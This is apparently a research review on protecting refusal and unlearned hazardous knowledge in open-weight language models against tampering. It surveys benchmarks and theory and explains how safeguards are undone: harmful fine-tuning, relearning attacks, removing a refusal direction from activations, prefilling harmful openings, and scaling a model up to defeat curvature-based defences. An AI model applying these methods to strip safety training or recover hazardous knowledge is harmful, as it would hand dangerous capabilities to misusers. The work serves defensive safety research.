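# Protecting refusal and protecting removed knowledge in open-weight language models

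## Two ways to make a published model safe

An open-weight language model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or OpenAI's gpt-oss, is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers who worry that people will misuse a model they publish, for example to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, have two broad ways to build safety into the model itself. They can train it to refuse harmful requests, or they can try to make sure it lacks the knowledge needed to answer them. Anyone who downloads the model can try to undo either safeguard, and one may be easier to undo than the other.

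### What a developer publishes

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware has full use of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training that set these numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and acquires most of its knowledge of subjects such as virology and computer networks.

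Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It adjusts the same weights in much the same way, but far less. Developers use it for safety training, in which they show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for declining such requests, until it declines them by default. Anyone else with the weights can also fine-tune the model, on different examples. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build from scratch. Thousands of steps of fine-tuning (a step is one small adjustment of the weights) may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

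A company that keeps its model's weights on its own servers can add safeguards outside the model. It can filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, close accounts, and withdraw a model that turns out badly. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found excessive sycophancy and encouragement of self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Once the weights are public, users can run the model on private hardware without the filters, and the developer cannot cut off their access, see what they do with the model, or recall the copies. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights.

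### Refusal and knowledge, separately

A refusal disposition is a trained tendency to decline harmful requests, whether or not the model could answer them. Removed knowledge is hazardous information that a model is meant to lack. A developer can remove knowledge by data filtering or by unlearning. Data filtering leaves chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Unlearning trains a finished model further to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest.

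Users can get around refusals with jailbreaks, prompts worded so that the model answers anyway. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that an attacker gains little by jailbreaking an unlearned model, because the model lacks the knowledge the attacker wants. However, deletion can make a model produce gibberish or invented answers. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, compared it with methods that leave the knowledge in place and steer the model away from using it. Steering keeps the model coherent, but a clever attacker may still be able to extract the information.

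A model can have either safeguard without the other. Suppose someone asks for technical help with a dangerous pathogen:

| | Knowledge present | Knowledge absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal intact** | The model declines. It could have answered correctly. | The model declines. It had no correct answer to withhold. |
| **Refusal gone** | The model complies, and the answer is right. | The model complies, and the answer is vague, garbled or confidently wrong. |

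To somebody chatting with the model, the two cells in the top row look the same. The bottom right cell is the odd one. By any test of willingness this model has failed completely, yet the person asking has received bad instructions. (The cell assumes that the model works from memory. Someone who pastes the relevant textbook chapter into the prompt has supplied the missing knowledge, a weakness that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues examined in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).)

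Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, score each combination of refusal (intact or stripped) and hazardous knowledge (present or absent). They multiply how often the model complies with dangerous requests by its accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice exam that stands in for hazardous knowledge. Ideally, they say, one would ask a model realistic dangerous questions and check its replies against expert answers, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one would itself be a hazard. As an invented example, suppose a model complies 5% of the time with its refusal intact and 95% without it, and scores 70% on the exam with the knowledge and 25% without it. Stripping the refusal then raises the product from 0.035 to 0.665 if the knowledge is present, and from about 0.01 to about 0.24 if it is absent.

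That last figure is high for a model that knows nothing only because guessing among the exam's four options earns 25%. With guessing subtracted, the model scores zero, however readily it answers.

### The attacker

Tampering means changing a model's weights or activations (the intermediate values it computes as it processes text) to weaken a safeguard. Attackers usually target a model's tendency to refuse with harmful fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of compliance with harmful requests. To try to recover removed knowledge, they use a relearning attack, which also trains the model further.

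*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker with unrestricted access to the weights but a reasonable limit on compute, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. It excludes anyone who would spend a significant fraction of the compute used for pretraining. This exclusion is sensible because such an attacker could train a model with no safeguards, and nothing a developer does to its own weights can prevent that.

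Attackers below that ceiling still vary a lot. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) distinguishes four tiers, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. Judging a safeguard only by whether it stops ordinary users would be a mistake, because a professional team can undo it once and post the resulting model for everyone else to download.

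The attacker also wants a model that still works. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the model becomes more compliant while largely keeping its general abilities. Its main comparison allows a relative drop of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without a limit like this, an attack that made the model agree to every request could count as successful even if the model were too damaged to help with any of them.

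The defender must also keep the model useful. Tamirisa and colleagues observe that a developer could make a model perfectly tamper-resistant by overwriting its weights with random noise. An attacker with a small budget would get nothing out of it, but neither would anyone else. They therefore score every safeguard on capability as well as safety. For knowledge removal, they check that the model still does well on the other subjects of a broad academic exam, and for refusal, they check that it can still hold a decent conversation.

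Tamper resistance is how much data, training and skill an attacker needs to undo a safeguard while keeping the model useful. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defender can only aim to make this difficult. They also note that researchers measure tamper resistance in different units (training steps, tokens, compute, effort), which can give very different results. An attacker who can run 100 steps can usually run several thousand for little more money. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the real bottleneck is finding good training data, and point out that the datasets and questions for WMDP, which are all fairly harmless, cost over $200,000 to make.

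### Measuring refusal

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. This rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets and on who decides what counts as compliance.

The measured success rate of a jailbreak depends on how many attempts are allowed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) sets out the common version of this measure, in which a request counts as a success if any one of up to *K* responses passes the judge. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of passing, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1%, 90 attempts produce at least one success about 60% of the time, though the chance of success on each attempt is still 1%.

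The choice of judge can matter even more. The crudest judges search the response for stock phrases of refusal and count everything else as compliance. Nguyen and colleagues used this method on an attack that translates requests into less widely spoken languages, and measured a success rate of 96.0%. With a language model grading by stricter criteria, the rate for the same attack was 2.7%. They also read the 50 final responses from one of the three models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

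Those stricter criteria come from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, who wanted a graded measure of harm in place of a yes or no. Their judge notes whether the model refused, then rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and again for how convincing it is. Rescaling puts both ratings between 0 and 1, and

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

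A refusal scores 0, as does an answer with the lowest rating on both criteria. An answer with ratings of 4 and 3 scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.625.

This is a big improvement on searching for phrases, and Souly and colleagues designed it to reflect ability as well as willingness. But a "convincing" answer isn't necessarily correct. A judge without the expertise to check a laboratory protocol can give high marks to a fluent but useless one, so the willing but ignorant model in the table may look more dangerous than it is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) deliberately sets ability aside and counts an attempt at a harmful request as harmful compliance even when it helps little. That rule is fair for studying refusal, as long as the result isn't taken as a measure of knowledge.

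### Measuring knowledge

Most of the evidence on knowledge removal in this comparison comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues built with experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions, while Tamirisa and colleagues used a version with 3,668. To avoid including dangerous information, the questions cover knowledge that leads to it, is closely related to it or forms part of it, on the assumption that a model that lacks this knowledge will also lack the rest. A low score therefore suggests that a model could not help much with a weapon, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could, because the model may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

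The questions look innocuous, so models rarely refuse them. Dombrowski and colleagues don't use a written reply at all. They take whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the score measures what the model knows even when it would have refused to answer in writing.

Chance is 25% because a model that picks blindly among four options is right one time in four. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. An accuracy of 40% then corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers, and 70% to knowing 60%. (A score far below 25% would be a reason for suspicion, since a model needs some way to recognise right answers in order to avoid them so reliably.)

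Models can use cues in the answer options to do better than random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. They therefore discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second test that scores each candidate answer separately, so that the model cannot compare the options.

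Instead of using exams, researchers can measure the model's loss on domain text, meaning how badly it predicts passages from, say, virology papers. The loss is the average of −log *p* over the passage, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that came next. A model that gives each a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives each a probability of one twentieth has a loss of 3.0. Loss can fall when the model has learned some of the material but its exam answers haven't changed yet. It can also fall because the model has picked up a field's vocabulary and style without the facts.

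These measures don't put refusal and knowledge on a common scale. A rise of ten points in attack success rate means that the model complies with ten more requests in every hundred. A rise of ten points on WMDP means, under the guessing formula, that the model can answer about another 13% of the questions without guessing, and the questions themselves are harmless. Expressing each result as a share of what the safeguard had taken away helps a little. If unlearning lowers WMDP accuracy from 70% to 28% and an attack raises it to 49%, half of the loss has returned. If refusal training lowers compliance from 95% to 5% and an attack raises it to 50%, half has returned there too. But the second model gives full answers to half of all requests, whereas the first has patchy knowledge, and a procedure with half its steps missing might be worthless or might be easy to complete from a library. It is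 more meaningful to compare how much data, training and skill an attacker needs to undo most of each safeguard while keeping the model in working order.

### Suppression and erasure

After unlearning, a model can score near 25% on the exam whether the knowledge has been erased from its weights or only suppressed, meaning that it is still in the weights but hard to reach.

Refusal training is designed to suppress answers while leaving the knowledge in the model. A model trained on filtered data never learns the unwanted material, to the extent that the filter worked. Researchers disagree about whether unlearning removes knowledge or only suppresses it, and about what would settle the question. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", takes as its standard the model that would have resulted from training without the unwanted data, so training a model to refuse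 does not qualify. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) instead counts a capability as erased if no prompt, password or other trigger recovers it while the weights stay fixed. Common unlearning methods pass that test, although the paper accepts that light fine-tuning can bring some of the knowledge back.

The looser definition may be enough for a company that never gives users access to the weights. It doesn't protect a published model, because an attacker who has the weights will change them. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also ties the definition to the attacker's access. According to the survey, suppressing behaviour works against people who can only send ordinary prompts, but protecting against people with full access requires true forgetting, which it calls an open challenge.

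One way to tell suppression from erasure is to test the model on held-out facts, which the attacker never trains on. Suppose a developer unlearns 1,000 facts and an attacker retrains the model on 500 of them. The return of those 500 does not show that they were still in the weights, because the model could have learned them again from the retraining. But if the other 500 also return, and cannot be inferred from the first 500, they must have been in the weights all along. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) uses this reasoning when it treats the return of such untrained facts as a sign of superficial unlearning.

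The argument for removing knowledge depends on whether unlearning erases it or only suppresses it. If the knowledge is only suppressed, an attacker can restore access to something the model already has, much as they would by undoing a refusal. If it is gone, the attacker has to find the hazardous material and train the model on it.

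## Theory: how much an attacker has to put back

A trained refusal is roughly one rule that covers many requests, so an attacker who reverses it for a few of them may reverse it for all. Facts are mostly independent of one another, so a model that has lost the date of a battle and the melting point of a compound doesn't recover the second by relearning the first. If this is right, undoing a refusal should take a few examples, while restoring erased knowledge should take about as many examples as there are missing facts.

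### Counting the missing information

One bit of information is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and choosing one of *m* equally likely options takes log₂ *m* bits. Specifying the answer to a four-option question therefore takes 2 bits, and specifying 1,000 independent answers takes 2,000 bits.

To undo a refusal, the attacker only has to change which rule the model follows. Suppose a model can already handle requests in 16 ways, from declining everything to answering everything. Choosing one of them takes 4 bits, however many requests the rule applies to.

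Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, work through both situations with toy models. In one, a learner is considering *m* possible rules and sees an example that only one of them predicts. That single example settles the matter for every future input, which may be why a little fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model already has. (A yes-or-no label can't deliver more than one bit on average, so the example has to be a telling one. A full answer to a harmful request is very telling for a model that would have declined it.)

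The toy model for separate pieces of knowledge is the coupon collector's problem. If each training example covers one of *n* facts at random, seeing all of them takes about *n* log *n* examples, or roughly 7,500 for 1,000 facts. The first 500 facts take about 700 examples, but the last one alone takes another 1,000 on average. An attacker with a list of all the facts would need only 1,000 examples, though compiling that list would take most of the effort.

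The 1,000 facts are hard to put back even though they amount to only 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, looked for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use a pretrained model's weights. With Olmo 3 32B, an open model, a program of 4,358 bits raised accuracy on grade-school maths problems from below 30% to 72.2%. That is about twice the information in the 1,000 facts, but the program helps with any number of new maths problems, while the 2,000 bits supply only those 1,000 answers. Anyone with a few worked examples can write such a program, but an attacker who doesn't have the missing facts can't make them up.

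*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result. Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Both results concern useful abilities, so they support the claim about refusal only by analogy. They also don't show that a small change is always enough to recover all of a latent ability. In the experiments of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, a smaller model, SmolLM3, kept improving on the maths test until the program had grown to about 6 gigabytes.

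### Testing what is left in the weights

The held-out test works because the facts are independent of one another. Fabien Roger argues in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024) that training on some of the lost facts should make the model try to answer questions about the others, but cannot give it the answers.

Suppose a model answered all 1,000 four-option questions correctly before unlearning and scores 25% afterwards. An attacker then trains it on 500 of the answers until it knows them perfectly:

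| | 500 facts used in training | 500 held-out facts | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge erased** | 100% | 25% | 62.5% |
| **Knowledge suppressed** | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The attacker has put in 1,000 bits in both cases. If the knowledge was only suppressed, 2,000 bits come out, so the other 1,000 must have already been in the weights. A score on the whole exam is a poor guide because it rises from 25% to 62.5% even if nothing was left to recover, as the last column shows. With 500 held-out questions, the standard error on a score of 25% is about 2 percentage points, so a score of 35% is unlikely to be luck.

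*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines erasure exactly. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, θ the weights after ordinary training and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. The fact is erased if *I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0, where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the paper's example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and if it had dated from 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should not have been predictably different. The definition applies only to questions whose answers nobody could guess from general knowledge, so the example uses neighbouring years rather than neighbouring centuries.

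In the held-out test, models treated with common unlearning methods regained most of their old accuracy on pretrained facts. Roger concluded that these methods are "much closer to refusal training than to information removal". *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) suggests a possible reason: unlearning may add one shared inhibitor that blocks a whole set of facts in certain contexts, and fine-tuning on part of the set removes the inhibitor for all of it. If so, the counting argument applies to suppressed knowledge as it does to refusal, because the attacker again has one thing to reverse.

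The test is better at exposing suppression than at proving erasure, because facts it fails to recover may still be in the weights. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering some would not uncover the rest. A comment under Roger's post describes a worse case, in which a model resists fine-tuning and recalls the hazardous material only when the prompt contains a password. The test would then indicate that the information was gone even though it was still in the weights.

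### When facts are not independent

Facts in a real field are correlated, which can greatly reduce how much information an attacker has to put back. Suppose the 1,000 facts come in 200 groups of five, and knowing any one fact in a group is enough to work out the other four. The set then holds 400 bits instead of 2,000. If the attacker trains on a random 500 facts, about 94% of the held-out facts share a group with at least one trained fact, and the held-out score would be about 95% even though the weights contained none of the answers before training. Someone who assumed the facts were independent would wrongly conclude that the unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge.

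Choosing questions carefully reduces this problem. Deeb and Roger filtered WMDP to drop questions that test skills or draw on the same piece of information. With a broad academic exam, they trained on some subjects and tested on others. But they accept that it is hard to split a capability such as coding into two halves where learning one doesn't help with the other. In his post, Roger is more optimistic about skills, arguing that writing Python also depends on information that can be removed, such as the syntax. Even so, he concedes that removal can't stop someone from applying permitted knowledge to a forbidden purpose, or stop a model from working out the forbidden knowledge again.

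Related knowledge also makes missing knowledge quicker to learn. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a related skill cut the information needed for a new task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is a problem for unlearning because the developer wants to remove the dangerous part of biology and keep the rest, which makes the dangerous part easier to relearn.

Some gains don't reflect knowledge. A model can learn from any set of similar questions to pick the longest option, which raises its WMDP score. Donoway and colleagues also distinguish learning the format of an answer from learning its content. Models learn format quickly, so one that produces gibberish after unlearning may gain several points just by relearning to answer with a letter.

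One commenter on Roger's post asks whether the held-out test is too strict. Even if everything about Harry Potter were perfectly removed from a model, the removal might leave a hole of exactly that shape, and a small amount of new training might bring all of it back. The reply is that an attacker could do that training too. I think the reply is right for a published model, because the developer cares about what an attacker can get out of the weights, however the weights came to store it.

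### The never-saw-it standard

Inference from related facts, shortcuts in the questions and practice with the format would all raise the test score of a model that had never held the knowledge. A fair test therefore compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the material, under the same attack. **Restoring removed knowledge should take as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it.** If restoring it takes much less effort, some of it was still in the weights.

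A relearning result is hard to interpret without this comparison because, as Deeb and Roger note, the number of training steps alone isn't enough to tell whether a model recovered a fact or learned it afresh. Their method also needs the comparison, because it works only if training on half of the facts doesn't help with the other half when the model had seen neither before. They checked this with randomly generated birthdays, and the highest score they could get from a model that had never seen any of them was 31.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. With 157 questions in each test set and several training runs to choose from, luck could account for much of the difference.

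A relearning attack can teach an image classifier to recognise a category it was never trained on. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), classifiers retrained without one category of image scored 0% on it. After one of the relearning attacks, they scored about 66% on average on the missing category in CIFAR-10, a small set of photographs, and about 85% in the larger TinyImageNet. Presumably a network that can already tell cats from lorries has most of what it needs to recognise a dog. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with generators retrained without the data. Every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits but more on celebrities' faces, so the same methods could look like erasure on one dataset and suppression on another.

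For language models the gap can be large. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) used facts about invented authors and scored how much of the forgotten text a Llama model with 3 billion parameters could reproduce. A model that never saw the text scored 0.064, and one that had unlearned it through RMU, a method that scrambles a model's activations on unwanted material, scored 0.054, so the unlearning looked complete. Fine-tuning both models on a mixture that included forgotten examples raised the first to 0.082 and the unlearned one to 0.755. Because this attack trained on the forgotten material itself, the 0.755 would be weak evidence of recovered knowledge without the 0.082 for comparison.

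A model can meet the standard and still be unsafe. If the missing facts are few and easy to find, an attacker can easily teach them even to a model that never had them. The comparison also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training a second model from scratch without the material. *UNO* left out its largest image dataset for that reason.

Refusal has no similar benchmark, because a model that never learned to refuse already does what the attacker wants and needs no further training. Any protection against tampering with refusal therefore has to come from making the attacker's training difficult.

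### How many training steps an attack takes

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, treat tamper resistance as a question of how fast training converges. Fine-tuning works by gradient descent. The attacker chooses a loss, such as how badly the model predicts compliant answers or hazardous facts, and each step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it fastest. The process ends near a point where the loss is almost flat. The number of steps *k* that is sure to be enough is

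*k* = (*L* × *d*)² / ε².

*L* is the maximum curvature of the loss, meaning the fastest rate at which its slope can change as the weights move. Long steps overshoot on a sharply curved surface, so the attacker has to take short ones. *d* is the distance in weight space from the published model to the flat point where the attack ends. ε is the tolerance, the slope at which the attacker stops. An attacker who accepts a rough result can set ε higher and finish sooner.

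The derivation starts from the fact that, with a step size of 1/*L*, each step lowers the loss by at least *g*²/(2*L*), where *g* is the steepness of the slope. The loss at the starting point can be at most *L* × *d*²/2 higher than at the end point, because the curvature limits how far the loss can climb over a distance *d*. So after *k* steps, the smallest *g* so far satisfies *k* × *g*²/(2*L*) ≤ *L* × *d*²/2, which rearranges to *g*² ≤ (*L* × *d*)²/*k*. Setting *g* equal to ε gives the formula. With *L* = 10, *d* = 2 and ε = 1, 400 steps are enough. If the distance is ten times greater, the formula gives 40,000.

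This guarantees that the attacker needs at most this many steps, but it doesn't guarantee the defender any protection, because a real attack may need far fewer. The square also depends on the setting. For a bowl-shaped loss and the best method that uses only slopes, the number of steps grows in proportion to the distance and to the square root of the curvature. In both cases, more curvature or more distance raises the number of steps in the guarantee.

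A trained refusal is a short distance from reversal because safety training moved the weights only slightly from where they were when the model still complied. The same is true of a suppressed fact, since the model could produce it before unlearning. Rosati and colleagues observe that pretrained weights generally lie close to good solutions for new tasks, so the distance *d* is already small, and that methods designed to increase it have worked badly.

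Distance by itself can't separate suppression from erasure, however. Suppose a small edit really did erase a fact. The original weights, which contained it, would still be a short distance away. But the attacker doesn't know which direction they lie in, and needs training data containing the fact to find out. The formula counts steps for someone who already has suitable data, whereas the counting argument is about how much data that person must bring. (For a model that never learned the fact, there may be no earlier version nearby at all.)

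Chen and colleagues give another reason for caution about distance. Across 30 unlearned models, the distance between the original and unlearned weights had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with how much knowledge an attack recovered, where −1 would be perfect prediction. A score based on *which* weights had changed reached −0.78. Random damage can move the weights a long way without removing any specific knowledge. Changes to weights that matter mainly for the forgotten material last better, because fine-tuning on other subjects hardly activates those weights and so hardly alters them. That protection weakens once the attacker has some of the forgotten material. In a test on cybersecurity questions, the pruning method that Chen and colleagues built on this idea also lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's general-knowledge score from 78.8% to 66.8%.

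### The limit on slowing training down

The formula leaves a defender with few options. Rosati and colleagues consider it impractical to trap the attacker at a bad flat point, since such points are rare, hard to find and easy to escape with a little added noise. Distance is small, so the remaining option is curvature. A developer can raise curvature enormously by rescaling parts of the network, which leaves the outputs unchanged but makes ordinary fine-tuning unstable.

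Rosati and colleagues built a defence of this kind and proved that an informed attacker can undo it. The curvature depends on how much the network's weight matrices can stretch the values passing through them. If the largest stretch is *M*, an attacker who makes the model about *k* times larger can reduce it to the *k*-th root of *M*. A stretch of 1,000,000 falls to 1,000 in a model twice the size and to 100 in one three times the size. The defender can square *M*, but the attacker then only has to double *k*. In a test on a small model, undoing one of the stronger settings raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A tenfold increase in size would be a much bigger obstacle with a model that already fills a rack of machines.

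The theorem applies to more than the paper's own defence. Under fairly standard assumptions about the network and its inputs, it shows that curvature can be raised without limit only through the weight matrices, so any defence that relies on raising it this way has the same weakness. The paper's broader conclusion, that every method of slowing harmful training has this weakness, is less well supported. It depends on ruling out distance and bad flat points as other ways to slow training, which the paper does mainly by citing earlier theory and failed attempts. The paper still considers such defences useful for preventing accidents, such as a customer's harmless fine-tuning weakening a model's refusals, and for deterring attackers with little skill or money.

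The mathematics does not depend on what the attacker is training the model to do, so the limit applies equally to a defence that protects refusal and to one that protects an unlearned model from relearning. Once the attacker has restored normal training speed, a few examples may be enough to reverse refusal or recover suppressed knowledge. If the knowledge was erased rather than suppressed, the attacker still has to supply the facts.

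## Studies of model internals: what refusal training and unlearning change

In the counting argument, a trained refusal is one small rule that leaves the model's knowledge intact, while erasure is quite different. Researchers can test this by comparing a model's internals before and after safety training or unlearning. They have found that refusal training changes rather little, and that some leading unlearning methods work in much the same way.

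### The first few words of an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible token. Safety training changes these probabilities. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in the answer the changes occur.

Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one set of probabilities is from another. Let *x* be the request and *y* the part of the answer already written. At the next position, the divergence between the safety-trained model and its base model (the pretrained version it was made from) is

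*D* = Σ *P*_safe(*v* | *x*, *y*) × log [*P*_safe(*v* | *x*, *y*) / *P*_base(*v* | *x*, *y*)],

where the sum runs over every token *v* that could come next. *D* is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. As an invented example, suppose the safety-trained model opens with an apology 99% of the time and with "Sure" 1% of the time, while the base model does so 10% and 90% of the time. The divergence is then about 2.2. If the models later split 60/40 and 55/45 between two words, it is only about 0.005.

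Qi and colleagues paired each of 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer and measured how much the safety-trained and base models' predictions diverged at each token of the answer. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. The two versions differ in how likely they are to begin such an answer. Once several tokens of it are in place, they predict nearly the same continuation, so safety training has barely changed the model's ability to write it.

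The models' behaviour fits this. The safety-trained Llama-2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening cut Gemma's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. When Qi and colleagues started the safety-trained models' answers with increasingly long pieces of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers rose from almost zero to more than 50%.

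Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't start by complying and then refuse partway through. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores answers the model wrote itself. Once these open with a refusal, the model almost never begins a harmful answer, so it gets little practice at stopping partway through one.

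Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This raised its divergence from the base model at later token positions and made it harder to jailbreak. The shallowness of refusal training is therefore a result of how developers usually train models, and they can partly correct it. However, fine-tuning also changes the opening tokens most, which helps explain why so few steps can undo a refusal.

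### A direction for refusal

At each layer, a model represents each token as an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a pattern in which the numbers rise and fall together, and researchers have found directions that track properties such as sentiment, topic and language. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows line up. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, or orthogonal.

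In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction in the activations that largely controls refusal. It separates typical activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. When the researchers removed this component, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. When asked about the health benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B then replied that the information could be dangerous.

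One direction among thousands is a very small part of a model, as the counting argument would predict. But refusal doesn't always depend on that direction alone. With the direction removed, Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9% of harmful test requests when it had no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), but with only 4.4% when it had its default one. Arditi and colleagues suspected that the prompt's wording did not fully explain the difference.

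Later work found that more than one direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal, in all the models it tested. A cone consists of all the positive mixtures of a few basic directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them gave the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features common to all refusals, plus other features that shape the style of each kind. Removing one direction left other components of refusal in place.

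Refusal looks less like a single switch in these results, but it still involves only five dimensions out of several thousand. Refusals of different kinds of requests also share a core, so much of what an attacker changes for one kind will carry over to the rest.

Developers can also train a model to rely less on a single refusal direction. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse while the refusal direction was randomly removed and part of a harmful answer was already written. Across four model families, this cut the success of six kinds of attack by about 95%. The evaluation did not cover fine-tuning, which is the more important test for a published model.

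### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal in place. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports a similar split. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, a simple classifier could identify the prompt as dangerous by layer 20 of the model, but the model still gave a harmful answer.

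*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested 38 such classifiers on 15 open models and found that internal readings of harm mix a judgement of the request with the model's plan for its reply. Readings that were independent of the plan did no better than an ordinary text classifier trained on the same examples. The apparent recognition of harm may therefore be little more than recognition of the topic.

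Even noticing the topic is useful to an unlearning method, however. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, depends on it.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues introduced RMU together with WMDP. It trains the model on two sets of text. The forget set contains hazardous material, such as papers on dangerous pathogens, and the retain set contains ordinary text from Wikipedia. The loss is

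*L* = ‖*h*(*x*_forget) − *c* × *u*‖² + α × ‖*h*(*x*_retain) − *h*₀(*x*_retain)‖².

Here *h* is the activation at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and *h*₀ is the activation at the same layer of a frozen copy of the original model. *u* is a random vector of length 1, and *c* is a large number that multiplies it. ‖·‖² is squared distance, and α sets the balance between forgetting and retaining.

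Training proceeds in four steps:

1. Run hazardous text through the model and measure how far its activations are from the large random vector.
2. Run ordinary text through both the model and the frozen copy, and measure how far apart their activations are.
3. Add the two distances, weighted by α, and adjust the weights to reduce the total.
4. Repeat until hazardous text reliably produces the random vector and ordinary text produces roughly what it did before.

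This loss doesn't target specific facts. A model could fully satisfy it while keeping everything it knew, by distinguishing hazardous text from other text and replacing its activations on the hazardous text with noise. Li and colleagues found that updating only three layers was enough in an early version of the method. Anything stored in later layers would stay in the weights, but those layers would receive noise as input on hazardous text.

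The first version of the method pushed activations from the state produced by calling the model an expert on a topic towards the state produced by calling it a novice. The random vector that replaced this direction is simpler and almost certainly means nothing to the model. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proved that a random direction is very likely to be nearly orthogonal to any given concept. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, its bound limits the chance of a cosine similarity above 0.05 or below -0.05 to about 1.2%. The paper also showed that the vector has to stay fixed during training. In a close variant of RMU, a fixed vector lowered the average WMDP score of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new vector at every step, the pushes cancelled out and the score stayed at 53.1%.

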